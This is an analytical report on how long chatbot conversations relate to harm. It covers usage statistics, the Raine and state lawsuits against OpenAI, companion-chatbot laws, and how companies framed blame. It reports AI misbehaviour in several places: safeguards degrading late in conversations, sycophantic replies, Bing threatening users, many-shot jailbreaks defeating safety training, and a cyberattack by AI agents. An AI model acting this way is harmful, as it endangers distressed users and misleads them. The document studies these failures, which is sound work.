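Some people use chatbots much more than the average user does. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI research that put use in July 2025 at about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 messages per user each week. Adam Raine's family reports that he had 300 chats a day. If each chat was a single message, he was sending about 80 times as many messages as the average user.

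*RealCompanion* (2026), a collection of long-running companion chats from ten people, is an extreme example of a few users producing most of the data. Two of them supplied 73% of the turns. The most active person produced 12,627 turns on 95 active days, or about 133 a day, while another produced 115 in total. Ten people cannot represent the public, but their chats show that an average over messages can mostly describe one or two people.

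*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined heavy users separately. It followed about 6,000 people who, on at least one day, had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the chatbot. Automated classifiers checked their conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Even among these heavy users, most triggered a given classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Regular emotional use was largely confined to the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

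The same team ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days, with instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day. A companion report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), gives an average of 5.32 minutes a day and a maximum of 27.65. The 10% of participants who used it most were socialising less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial than at the start. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so growing dependence may have led some participants to use ChatGPT more.

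Daily usage time also doesn't show how long conversations are, since someone who uses a chatbot for 28 minutes a day may have one long conversation or ten short ones. The trial is evidence about heavy use, but it cannot show whether safeguards weaken within a conversation.

### Long conversations and the share of harm

Even if long conversations are much more dangerous, they may account for only a minority of the harm. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are long, and let *r* be how many times as likely a long conversation is to end in harm as a short one. The long conversations' share of all harmful conversations is

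p·r ÷ (p·r + 1 − p)

If 1% of conversations are long, and each is 20 times as likely as a short one to end in harm, then long conversations account for about 17% of the harmful ones (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99)). They would account for half only if each were 99 times as likely as a short one to end in harm.

The result is sensitive to where "long" begins. The last column below uses the 3.7% of WildChat conversations that had more than 10 exchanges.

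| Risk of a long conversation relative to a short one | Share of harm if 1% are long | Share of harm if 3.7% are long |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% | 3.7% |
| 5 times | 5% | 16% |
| 20 times | 17% | 43% |
| 99 times | 50% | 79% |

A conversation with 20 times as many replies has 20 times as many chances to fail, so a ratio of 20 could arise even if safeguards did not weaken. To show that length also raises the risk per reply, a company would have to find that long conversations account for a larger share of harmful replies than of all replies.

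The example can support arguments for and against focusing on long conversations. A company that strengthened safeguards only in long conversations would miss 83% of harmful conversations. But long conversations are just 1% of the total, and reviewing or interrupting one would prevent, on average, 20 times as much harm as doing the same to a short one.

Nobody outside the chatbot companies can say how common long conversations are. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people harmed by chatbot use and from those close to them. Clinicians found intensive use described in 42 of them (22.7%). The true share may well be higher, since the survey did not systematically ask about intensive use and many people may not have mentioned it. Among the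 64 reports that gave a duration, the median was 12 months of use. Morrin and colleagues warn against treating the figures as estimates of prevalence, because the respondents chose to come forward and nobody verified their accounts. Intensive use can also consist of many short conversations.

The companies that run chatbots have better data. OpenAI already counts crisis messages, and it could sort them by how far into a conversation they appear to see what share of the safeguard failures happened late in long conversations.

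### Whether companies invite length

Even if long conversations are unusual, chatbot companies have been open to them. In the same weeks that Microsoft was limiting Bing sessions, it told users it was "experimenting with even longer chat sessions". Several later product changes across the industry have made extended use easier.

An exchange averaged about 1,250 tokens in the shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, so Llama 3.1's 128,000-token context would hold roughly 100 exchanges.

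Memory is another factor. Less than three months after imposing the Bing cap, Microsoft (2023) announced that users would be able to return to old chats and that it was exploring ways to bring context from one chat into the next. ChatGPT gained memory across chats in April 2025, according to Morrin and colleagues. In the reports they studied, harm most often began between April and September 2025. They note that an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o appeared in the same month as the memory feature, and that chatbot use was already growing. The timing therefore cannot establish that memory was responsible.

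Memory also makes the statistics on length less informative, as it did in Raine's case, because many short conversations can work like one long one. A single conversation can also stretch over days. Conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories lasted 16.6 hours on average but averaged only six exchanges, so that time must include long breaks.

A chatbot can prolong a conversation by ending its reply with a question or an offer. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period they studied. Some of that rise could be a result of longer conversations rather than a cause, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to take up a suggestion.

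The trial by OpenAI and MIT provides better evidence that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it, because the researchers assigned the versions of ChatGPT at random. Participants spent significantly more time with the voice versions than with text, and the most time with a voice version instructed to be more engaging. Speaking may take longer than typing, but that would not explain why participants spent more time with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. At equal durations, participants who used voice reported less loneliness and dependence than those who used text.

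An agent can work for hours on a single instruction, filling its context with its own steps while the user writes almost nothing. A count of the user's messages would class such a session as short, although the model may be processing far more text than in an ordinary chat.

The companies reply, according to Moore and colleagues, that they do not optimise their products for time spent. Even if this is true, their products could still encourage long use, because companies train models partly on which replies people prefer, and a reply that pleases the user may also keep them talking. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of training signal at Anthropic. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those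 with at least a moderate potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its models to win users' approval could therefore reinforce such replies without measuring time spent.

Romantic messages may also keep people talking, since longer conversations followed them in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A company could test this by comparing how long people talk to versions of its chatbot with and without memory, declarations of affection or closing questions. It would then know how much of the long use it called exceptional came from its own design. Courts may ask whether the company could have foreseen that use.

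## How courts and lawmakers have used the claim

In a lawsuit over a chatbot's harmful replies, much depends on whether the maker could have foreseen how the person would use it. In its defence against Adam Raine's family, OpenAI disputed that it could have foreseen how he would use its chatbot, but it did not base this argument on the length of his conversations.

### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

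Raine and Raine (2025) brought seven claims in *Complaint*. Four concern the product, alleging defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death, and a "survival" claim, which lets the family sue for wrongs done to Adam before he died.

OpenAI filed its answer, the formal response to a complaint, on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company wrote that "his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". To the extent that anything had caused it, OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse", "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, among other things. Defendants usually list every defence they might need in their answer, because they can lose the right to raise one later, so the list does not show which defences OpenAI could prove.

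The company supported its position with several points:

- **Terms of use.** Raine was 16, and the terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. They also prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm and getting round its protections.
- **Bypassed protections.** OpenAI argued that he had disguised his intentions to avoid the warnings.
- **Earlier risk factors.** He had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.
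- **Other people.** MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI wrote that Raine had described reaching out to people he trusted, with cries for help "which he said were ignored".
- **Limited liability.** OpenAI also relied on terms restricting its liability, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports.

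Only the first two points concern misuse. The third and fourth are about other possible causes of the death, and they would be just as strong if Raine had followed every rule. They may also weaken the claim that his use was unforeseeable, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be suicidal and to have nobody else to talk to.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response disturbing and said the company was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT the way it had programmed the chatbot to act. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter, according to The Decoder.

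In an August 2025 post, OpenAI described the weakening of safeguards in long conversations as a breakdown it was working to prevent, and did not call long use misuse. In November, it alleged that Raine had misused ChatGPT by breaking the terms and evading the warnings. A person can do both in a single message, and months of conversation need not involve either. The argument that Raine misused ChatGPT by talking to it for too long combines claims that OpenAI made separately.

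### Defects, warnings and misuse in California law

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be responsible even if the maker was careful. The rule applies to products, not services or ideas, so a court has to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025, in a case about the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the design of Character.AI's app go ahead against the company. That ruling does not bind California's courts. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided the Setzer case.

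California has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the injured person first shows that the design caused the harm. The maker must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

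The second test considers possible fixes. Microsoft had capped Bing's sessions within days of the first complaints, so a cap was feasible, although it would also have erased a user's earlier warning signs. The Raines proposed a different fix. They argued, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. This fix would work at any conversation length, so the family would not need to prove that safeguards weaken.

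Under strict liability for failure to warn, a maker must warn of a substantial danger if ordinary users would not recognise it and the maker knew about it, or the best scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed it. Most people would not guess that a chatbot that recommends a suicide hotline at first may give a very different answer after a few hundred messages. If OpenAI knew this, it had a specific danger to warn users about.

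Misuse is a defence, so the maker has to prove it. Under California's standard jury instruction, the misuse must have been "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and jurors must therefore regard it as the only cause of the harm. Breaking the terms of use is not enough by itself. OpenAI's rule against bypassing the protections may help to show that it foresaw attempts to do so, because a maker that forbids something has usually thought of it.

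Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what the maker pays. If a jury values a family's loss at $10 million and finds the user 30% at fault, the maker's liability falls to $7 million. If the jury instead finds that the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause, the maker owes nothing. OpenAI therefore has much more to gain from proving "unforeseeable use" than from proving misuse alone.

Even if long conversations make up only 1% of the total, a company that has measured that share knows they happen and can foresee them. In February 2023, Microsoft published its figure for a product that ran on OpenAI's technology. In March 2025, weeks before Raine died, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their research on emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest users. OpenAI would struggle to persuade a jury that it had not foreseen people talking to ChatGPT for hours about their feelings.

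A long conversation can also make a particular danger easier to foresee, because months of flagged messages give the company much more to act on than one ambiguous message does. According to Raine's family, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. The dispute is about whether the company could have foreseen one user's crime, rather than a general way of using ChatGPT. The argument that it could not have known becomes weaker as a user reveals more over a conversation.

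### One admission, two uses

Both sides in a case like Raine's could use OpenAI's August statement. The family could cite it as evidence of a defect that OpenAI had admitted. An ordinary user would expect a suicide safeguard to work as well late in a long conversation as at the start, and OpenAI had acknowledged that it might not. The family could also argue that OpenAI had "learned over time" of the problem, so it could have warned users or changed the design.

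OpenAI could emphasise the other half of the same passage, where it says its safeguards are more reliable in "common, short exchanges". If common use is the intended use, the product mostly works as intended. The company could present the weakness as a known limit of a technology that is safe for most people, and cite the statement as proof that it was candid. This would help most with the risk-benefit test, in which jurors consider all of a product's benefits. It would help much less with the misuse defence, because by describing failures in long conversations, the company showed it knew that people had them.

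OpenAI's statement is limited as proof because the company published it more than four months after Raine died on 11 April 2025. To win on failure to warn, the family has to show what the company knew, or could have known, while he was still using ChatGPT. The phrase "learned over time" suggests earlier knowledge but gives no date. Microsoft's 2023 explanation came early enough, but it concerned a search chatbot that answered in the wrong tone. The 2024 research also came early enough, and its many-shot prompts overcame the safety training of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but those prompts were deliberate attacks. OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter if they show when its staff first saw safeguards fail late in conversations.

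In a case about harm after 26 August 2025, the family could cite OpenAI's post to prove that the company knew of the risk. OpenAI could reply that it had by then told the public about it. But a statement on a company's website may not be an adequate warning if most users never see it. ChatGPT's break reminders reach the right people at about the right time, but they suggest resting and do not warn that the chatbot's safeguards may have weakened.

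The Raines have also made an argument about conversation length that does not rely on the August post. They attribute GPT-4o's lower score on a newer safety test to the switch from single prompts to conversations. But they also argue that ChatGPT's replies to Adam were already poor in the autumn of 2024. If jurors accept that the safeguards were weak from the start, the family does not need the claim about long conversations. The family may be safer presenting it as one defect among several, because a case built entirely on length would fail if OpenAI could show that the worst replies came early in new sessions.

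### Whether a jury would hear it

California's hearsay rule excludes most out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. An exception allows a plaintiff to use a defendant's own statements against it, including statements by people the defendant authorised to speak on the subject. An official blog post almost certainly qualifies, but an ordinary employee's remark may not. The Decoder mentions an OpenAI developer who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". The family would have to show that the developer was speaking for the company or find another way to introduce the remark.

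The exception does not let OpenAI use its own post in its own favour, to prove that its safeguards are reliable in short exchanges. OpenAI could instead call an employee to testify to this, and the family's lawyers could cross-examine that person. But if the family introduces the sentence about long interactions, another rule lets OpenAI introduce the rest of the passage on the same subject, so the jury would probably hear both parts of the passage or neither.

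A separate rule, section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. Without this protection, companies might delay repairs for fear that a jury would treat them as admissions of fault. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed a crash on an aluminium gearbox, and the court allowed the jury to learn that the maker had later switched to a stronger metal.

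The Raines allege both defective design and negligence. A judge could therefore let jurors consider OpenAI's later repairs, such as its retraining for long conversations, when deciding whether the design was defective, but instruct them to ignore those repairs when deciding whether the company was negligent. The sentence admitting that safeguards can weaken is easier to introduce than the repairs because it describes a problem and is not itself a safety measure. The judge could still exclude any of this evidence if the risk of unfairness substantially outweighed its value as proof.

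The result could be different in a federal court, such as the one hearing the case about the Florida State University shooting. The federal rule on later repairs also bars using them to prove a product defect or the need for a warning. A court in San Francisco could therefore admit evidence of OpenAI's improvements that the Florida court would exclude, unless the plaintiff in Florida offered it for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI disputed this.

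### The coordinated California cases

The Raine suit is one of many private suits. Some describe delusions that grew with extended use, while others concern suicide or murder, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more in San Francisco in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

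Many of the group's cases are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, where one judge handles the issues they share before trial. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, or on whether jurors may hear the August statement, could therefore affect many families. Plaintiffs were still adding cases in October 2026. The rules on misuse and later repairs come from lawsuits about machinery and vehicles, and it is still unclear how judges will apply them to a chatbot.

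Coordination could also produce better evidence about conversation length. Lawyers with dozens of transcripts could check how far into each conversation the first harmful reply appeared. For comparison, they would need OpenAI's records of similar conversations that ended well.

### The state suits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies partly on two of OpenAI's admissions to show that the company knew of the dangers, but it does not quote the August 2025 statement about long conversations. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when a user entered something unsafe. In April 2025, the company wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

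Neither admission depends on the length of the conversation, which may make them more useful to Florida, because OpenAI cannot answer that the fault appears only in unusual use. But the April admission fits some of Florida's examples poorly. OpenAI made it while withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that it had released days earlier. Raine died two weeks before the admission, and Allan Brooks began his conversation about mathematics a week after it. Florida names both as victims of GPT-4o. The model may well have been too flattering before and after the update, but the admission does not establish this.

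Florida blames OpenAI for long conversations. It alleges that ChatGPT "consistently provides responses that prolong conversation", that its memory draws people further in, and that the company benefits from the extra training data and subscriptions. It lists features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" among OpenAI's unfair practices. If Florida can prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage long use, it will have a strong answer to any claim that such use was unforeseeable. OpenAI denies that it optimises for time spent, and its internal experiments could reveal whether it does.

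Florida also anticipates a misuse defence in its complaint, arguing that OpenAI had a duty to warn of dangers even when people did not use ChatGPT as intended. It adds that the public could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because the company did nothing to make people aware of it. A user who had been told that safeguards may weaken could at least start a new conversation. Under the state's consumer protection law, Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each violation if OpenAI "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so evidence of what the company knew affects the penalty as well as the verdict.

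Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in separate state courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The OpenAI admissions that Bernard and Hendrix mention concern a cyberattack by the company's AI agents in July 2026. It is unclear from their account whether any of the eight states also quotes the statement about long conversations.

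That statement would be useful in a deception case. Consumer protection law mainly concerns what a company led people to believe, so a user's own conduct matters less than in a product liability case. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing that its protections could weaken, the states could argue that it omitted an important fact. OpenAI could answer that it publicly disclosed the problem in August 2025, though this would help it more with advertising after that date than before it.

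Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states call the harms foreseeable. It also notes that all of their allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the newer version is not clearly safer. In a statement reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI defended its protections and listed "break reminders", its response to long sessions, among the safeguards it already had.

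British Columbia also sued in September 2026, and California followed in November. But the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about the July cyberattack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable", not about conversations with distressed users.

Lawsuits like these can change products without a final verdict. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. A similar agreement with OpenAI could include rules on long sessions, whether or not any court had decided that long conversations weaken safeguards.

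### Laws that require reminders

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions both require chatbot companies to interrupt long sessions with a notice every three hours, but the laws cover different people.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, AI companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Who must see the reminder | Users the company knows are minors | All users |
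| When | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction | At the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
| Content | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | The user is not communicating with a human |
| Enforcement | People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

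Neither law limits how long a session can last. Both also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and this duty applies from the first message.

The laws cover "companion" chatbots, which California and New York define differently. California's definition includes systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. ChatGPT fits California's definition fairly easily, because a system only has to be capable of such a relationship. OpenAI could argue that New York's definition does not cover ChatGPT, because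 the company designed it as a general assistant.

Raine would have qualified for California's reminders only if OpenAI had known he was a minor, and Brooks, an adult, would not have qualified. New York's law would have covered an adult, but a notice that ChatGPT is not human would not have addressed Brooks's mistake. He knew he was talking to a machine but believed what it told him about his discovery.

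The experiments give little support for a three-hour interval. At one exchange a minute, a person would receive 180 replies before the first reminder. The models Salmani and Lewis tested had become much less safe by 101 messages, which a user would reach in about 50 minutes at that pace. The user would reach Microsoft's threshold of 15 questions in 15 minutes. Roose's entire conversation with Bing lasted two hours. In the clinical tests, some chatbots missed scattered warning signs within five user messages, and others stopped recommending help after a single refusal.

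Time is also a poor measure of how much text the model has to process, because people leave conversations and come back to them. A company that counted breaks as part of a continuing interaction would send reminders to people who had written almost nothing. If it restarted the timer after every pause, someone who returned to the same conversation every evening for a month might never see a reminder, even though the model would be processing a very long context.

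A rule based on the number of messages would be closer to the mechanism, but no single number would suit every chatbot. In conversations of identical length, Claude Opus 5 handled scattered warning signs far better than GPT-5.5 did. Training has also changed how well OpenAI's models maintain their safeguards in long conversations, so a limit that was right for one model could be wrong for its successor a few months later.

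The reminders also go to the user, while much of the laboratory evidence concerns reminders to the model. Reminders to the model placed near the end of the context restored most refusals in several experiments, and repeating instructions also helped models detect suicidal statements. A rule requiring companies to repeat the model's safety instructions during long conversations would have better experimental support than one requiring a message that tells users to rest. But outsiders would find it harder to check, because users can see a notice on their screen but not the hidden text that the model receives.

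Lawmakers may have had another purpose for break reminders. A break can help someone who is losing sleep or neglecting friends, even if the chatbot's replies are as safe in the third hour as in the first. There is also little evidence for this benefit. Participants in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab all averaged less than half an hour a day, so the trial could not test the effect of a three-hour session or of a reminder to end one.

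SB 243's reporting rules could eventually produce better evidence. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number alone would be of little use because it omits cases in which a chatbot should have referred someone and did not. In Raine's case, the more than 100 referrals OpenAI counted would appear in such a report as a safeguard working more than 100 times. If California also required companies to audit a random sample of conversations containing signs of suicide risk, and to publish the share of failed replies by how far into the conversation they came, lawmakers could see whether safety actually changed at three hours or any other limit.

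## How the wording assigns blame

Most people will encounter the claim about long conversations as a few phrases in a company post or a news report. Communication researchers call such a selective description a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes framing as choosing some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable in a text. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, US news coverage during the Cold War presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their "atheistic aggression" as the moral fault, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

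Wording can change people's decisions even when the facts are identical. Entman cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers said one programme would save 200 of them, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers said 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Evidence of what the companies' words imply therefore does not show how readers responded to them.

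### Problem, cause, judgement and remedy

In 2023 Microsoft treated chatbot replies that included threats and declarations of love as a problem of style, writing mildly that some were not "in line with our designed tone". OpenAI described a more serious problem in 2025, but it too presented the failure as a departure from a sound plan, writing that its systems "did not behave as intended". People suing OpenAI reject that definition. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), lawyers for a user named Jacob Irwin write that what happened to him was the predictable result of design choices, "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case".

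The companies' explanations of the cause differ more. Microsoft partly blamed what users did, while OpenAI blamed its own model and filter.

| Phrase | Cause it points to | Company decision it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "prompted/provoked" (Microsoft) | The user's conduct | How Microsoft prepared the chatbot for hostile users |
| "can confuse the model" (Microsoft) | The length of the session | Opening the test without a tight session limit |
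| "didn't fully envision" (Microsoft) | An unexpected kind of use | Which uses Microsoft tested before the launch |
| "safety training may degrade" (OpenAI) | The model | How OpenAI trained and tested the model for long conversations |
| "the classifier underestimates the severity" (OpenAI) | The filter | Why OpenAI had set the blocking threshold where it was |

Each phrase could be accurate and still leave out a decision. If OpenAI had trained the model mainly on short examples, as developers usually do, it could have written, "We trained the model mainly on short conversations, and it is less safe in long ones." That sentence would describe the same weakness but begin with something the company did.

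Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI did describe its own decisions. It wrote that it had "specified a single ideal model behavior for all of our users" before adding protections for teenagers, and that its first measures had prioritized acute self-harm. Both choices could matter to a 16-year-old whose early messages were about loneliness. But OpenAI mentioned them as background to its plans and did not connect them with any failure.

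Neither company condemned its users. Microsoft thanked people for long sessions and wrote that the only way to improve the product was to have them "doing exactly what you all are doing". It also justified the public release by adding that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". OpenAI wrote of "a deep responsibility to help those who need it most", but did not accept responsibility for having harmed people in distress.

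Both of Microsoft's proposed remedies relied on the user. Most of OpenAI's relied on the company, with break reminders as the main exception. OpenAI mentioned the reminders again in October 2025, when Fortune asked about Steven Adler's analysis of the Allan Brooks transcript. A spokesperson said the conversation involved "an earlier version of ChatGPT" and listed "encouraging breaks during long sessions" among the improvements since then, along with stronger safeguards and referrals to professional help.

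By May 2026, OpenAI was describing updates that help ChatGPT respond safely "when risk emerges over time". In 2025, it had written that the model's training got worse as the conversation grew. In the new phrase, the risk changes instead, and a reader will probably associate that risk with the user. The phrase may be accurate, because the 2026 updates dealt with warning signs spread over many messages, which is a different fault from weakening safety training. But a reader who saw only the later post would not learn that the model itself might become less reliable.

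### Whether "common" use deflects blame

The charge of deflection depends heavily on the word "common" in OpenAI's contrast between long interactions and "common, short exchanges". The word means frequent, but it can also suggest normal. A reader who takes it in the second sense will judge ChatGPT by requests for recipes and homework help, and will see a suicidal person who writes for hours as an exception. But a suicide safeguard exists for people who are exceptions in this sense, so how well it works for everyone else is weak evidence of whether it is good enough. There are also many such people, since OpenAI's own estimates imply that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

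The day after the post, a company spokesperson went slightly further, saying that the safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. This wording resembles product instructions, and it makes a long conversation sound like use outside the recommended conditions.

Critics also object that OpenAI helped make long conversations common. Carlton (2025), in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*, writes that the company designed ChatGPT to ask follow-up questions and extend conversations, and that Adam Raine was using it for four hours a day by March 2025. Carlton is policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, and was a technical expert on the Raine case. She argues that AI companies cannot boast of their technology and then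 "hide behind" supposed design limitations when it causes harm. If OpenAI encouraged long use, its contrast between common and long conversations leaves out its own part in making conversations long.

There is also a good case for OpenAI's wording. The company described a specific failure, called it a "breakdown", placed the fault in its own product and did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. It also had to draw some contrast between short and long conversations, because a useful warning has to specify when the danger is greater.

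OpenAI's opponents could also use the admission against it, so a company that cared only about avoiding blame would have had good reason to leave it out. Three weeks later, Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that OpenAI "was forced to admit that its systems were flawed". A December commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that the harm to users was "foreseeable and preventable", and cited the weakening of safeguards in long conversations to explain why heavy users had suffered most.

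How far the admission went against OpenAI's interest depends on the alternatives. The company published it on the day the Raines sued, when silence would also have hurt the company. Saying that safeguards can weaken late in long conversations is less damaging than saying that they were poor from the first weeks, as the family alleges, or that the company released the model too early.

OpenAI's post can be roughly compared with other companies' statements. *What Comes After Harm* (2025) examined 1,060 incidents involving AI and found that the party responsible had made a public statement in 541 (51%). These statements ranged from acknowledgement to deflection and did not often commit the party to a remedy. OpenAI acknowledged a fault and listed planned repairs, so its post was more forthcoming than many. But a promise to improve is weak evidence of candour, because such promises are also made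 when a fault is hard to deny. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes incidents of this kind, including politically biased output from Google's Gemini chatbot.

On the wording alone, the charge of deflecting blame onto users fits Microsoft better than OpenAI, because only Microsoft named users' provocation as a cause. OpenAI's August post, which said its systems had failed to behave "as intended", drew attention away from the company's decisions without directing it at the user's conduct. OpenAI did blame the user in its November court filing, which attributed the harm partly to Raine's "unintended use", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

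### How journalists and the family retold it

Many journalists treated the companies' explanations as confessions. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* and The Express Tribune's *Microsoft admits Bing cannot conduct long chat sessions* (2023) both use "admits" in the headline. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* has a more neutral headline, but the article reports that Microsoft "admitted" it had not envisioned people using the chatbot for entertainment. AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior* reports that Microsoft "blamed" the length of the conversations.

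At least one journalist noticed the suggestion that users were responsible, and opened TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* with the joke that "it's all your fault, people". Prakash wrote in a headline that the bot "gets emotional if it works for too long", which makes the chatbot sound like a tired employee and leaves both the user and Microsoft out of the explanation.

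A reader's expectations can reverse the meaning of a phrase. Microsoft called the mirroring of a user's tone "a non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting", meaning that it was hard to trigger. TweakTown took this as reassurance that most people would never see it, but TechRadar reported that Microsoft had admitted to a "non-trivial" issue that could lead to more serious outcomes.

The verb "admits" may make a company look worse, but it doesn't challenge the company's explanation of the cause. Entman distinguishes challenging a frame from merely including scattered facts that conflict with it. TechRadar's article includes such a fact, the chatbot's threat to Marvin von Hagen, which probably came in its first reply to him. TechRadar suggests that conflicting rules produced the threat, but still presents long conversations as the problem in its headline.

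News reports on OpenAI's statement emphasised different parts of it. Gizmodo's headline omits both the length of the conversation and the word "may", so OpenAI appears to admit a more general failure than it did. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) leads with the remedy and reports the weakness further down, under the heading "Technical Challenges". Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), from the same week, concerned an earlier post in which OpenAI had said that ChatGPT was too agreeable. Its commentator thought the company was acting out of self-interest but might still "do the right thing for the wrong reasons". These three examples cannot show how the press as a whole reacted, but readers of different outlets could have come away with quite different ideas of what OpenAI had said.

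The Raines and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, went further than the journalists and rejected OpenAI's account at every point.

| | OpenAI, August 2025 | The Raines and Edelson |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Systems that "did not behave as intended" | A chatbot that acted as OpenAI had programmed it to |
| Cause | Safety training that may degrade as a conversation grows | A rushed release |
| Moral judgement | A responsibility to help people in distress | Blame for putting speed and market share before safety |
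| Remedy | Stronger safeguards, with reminders to take breaks | A guarantee that ChatGPT is safe, or the withdrawal of GPT-4o |

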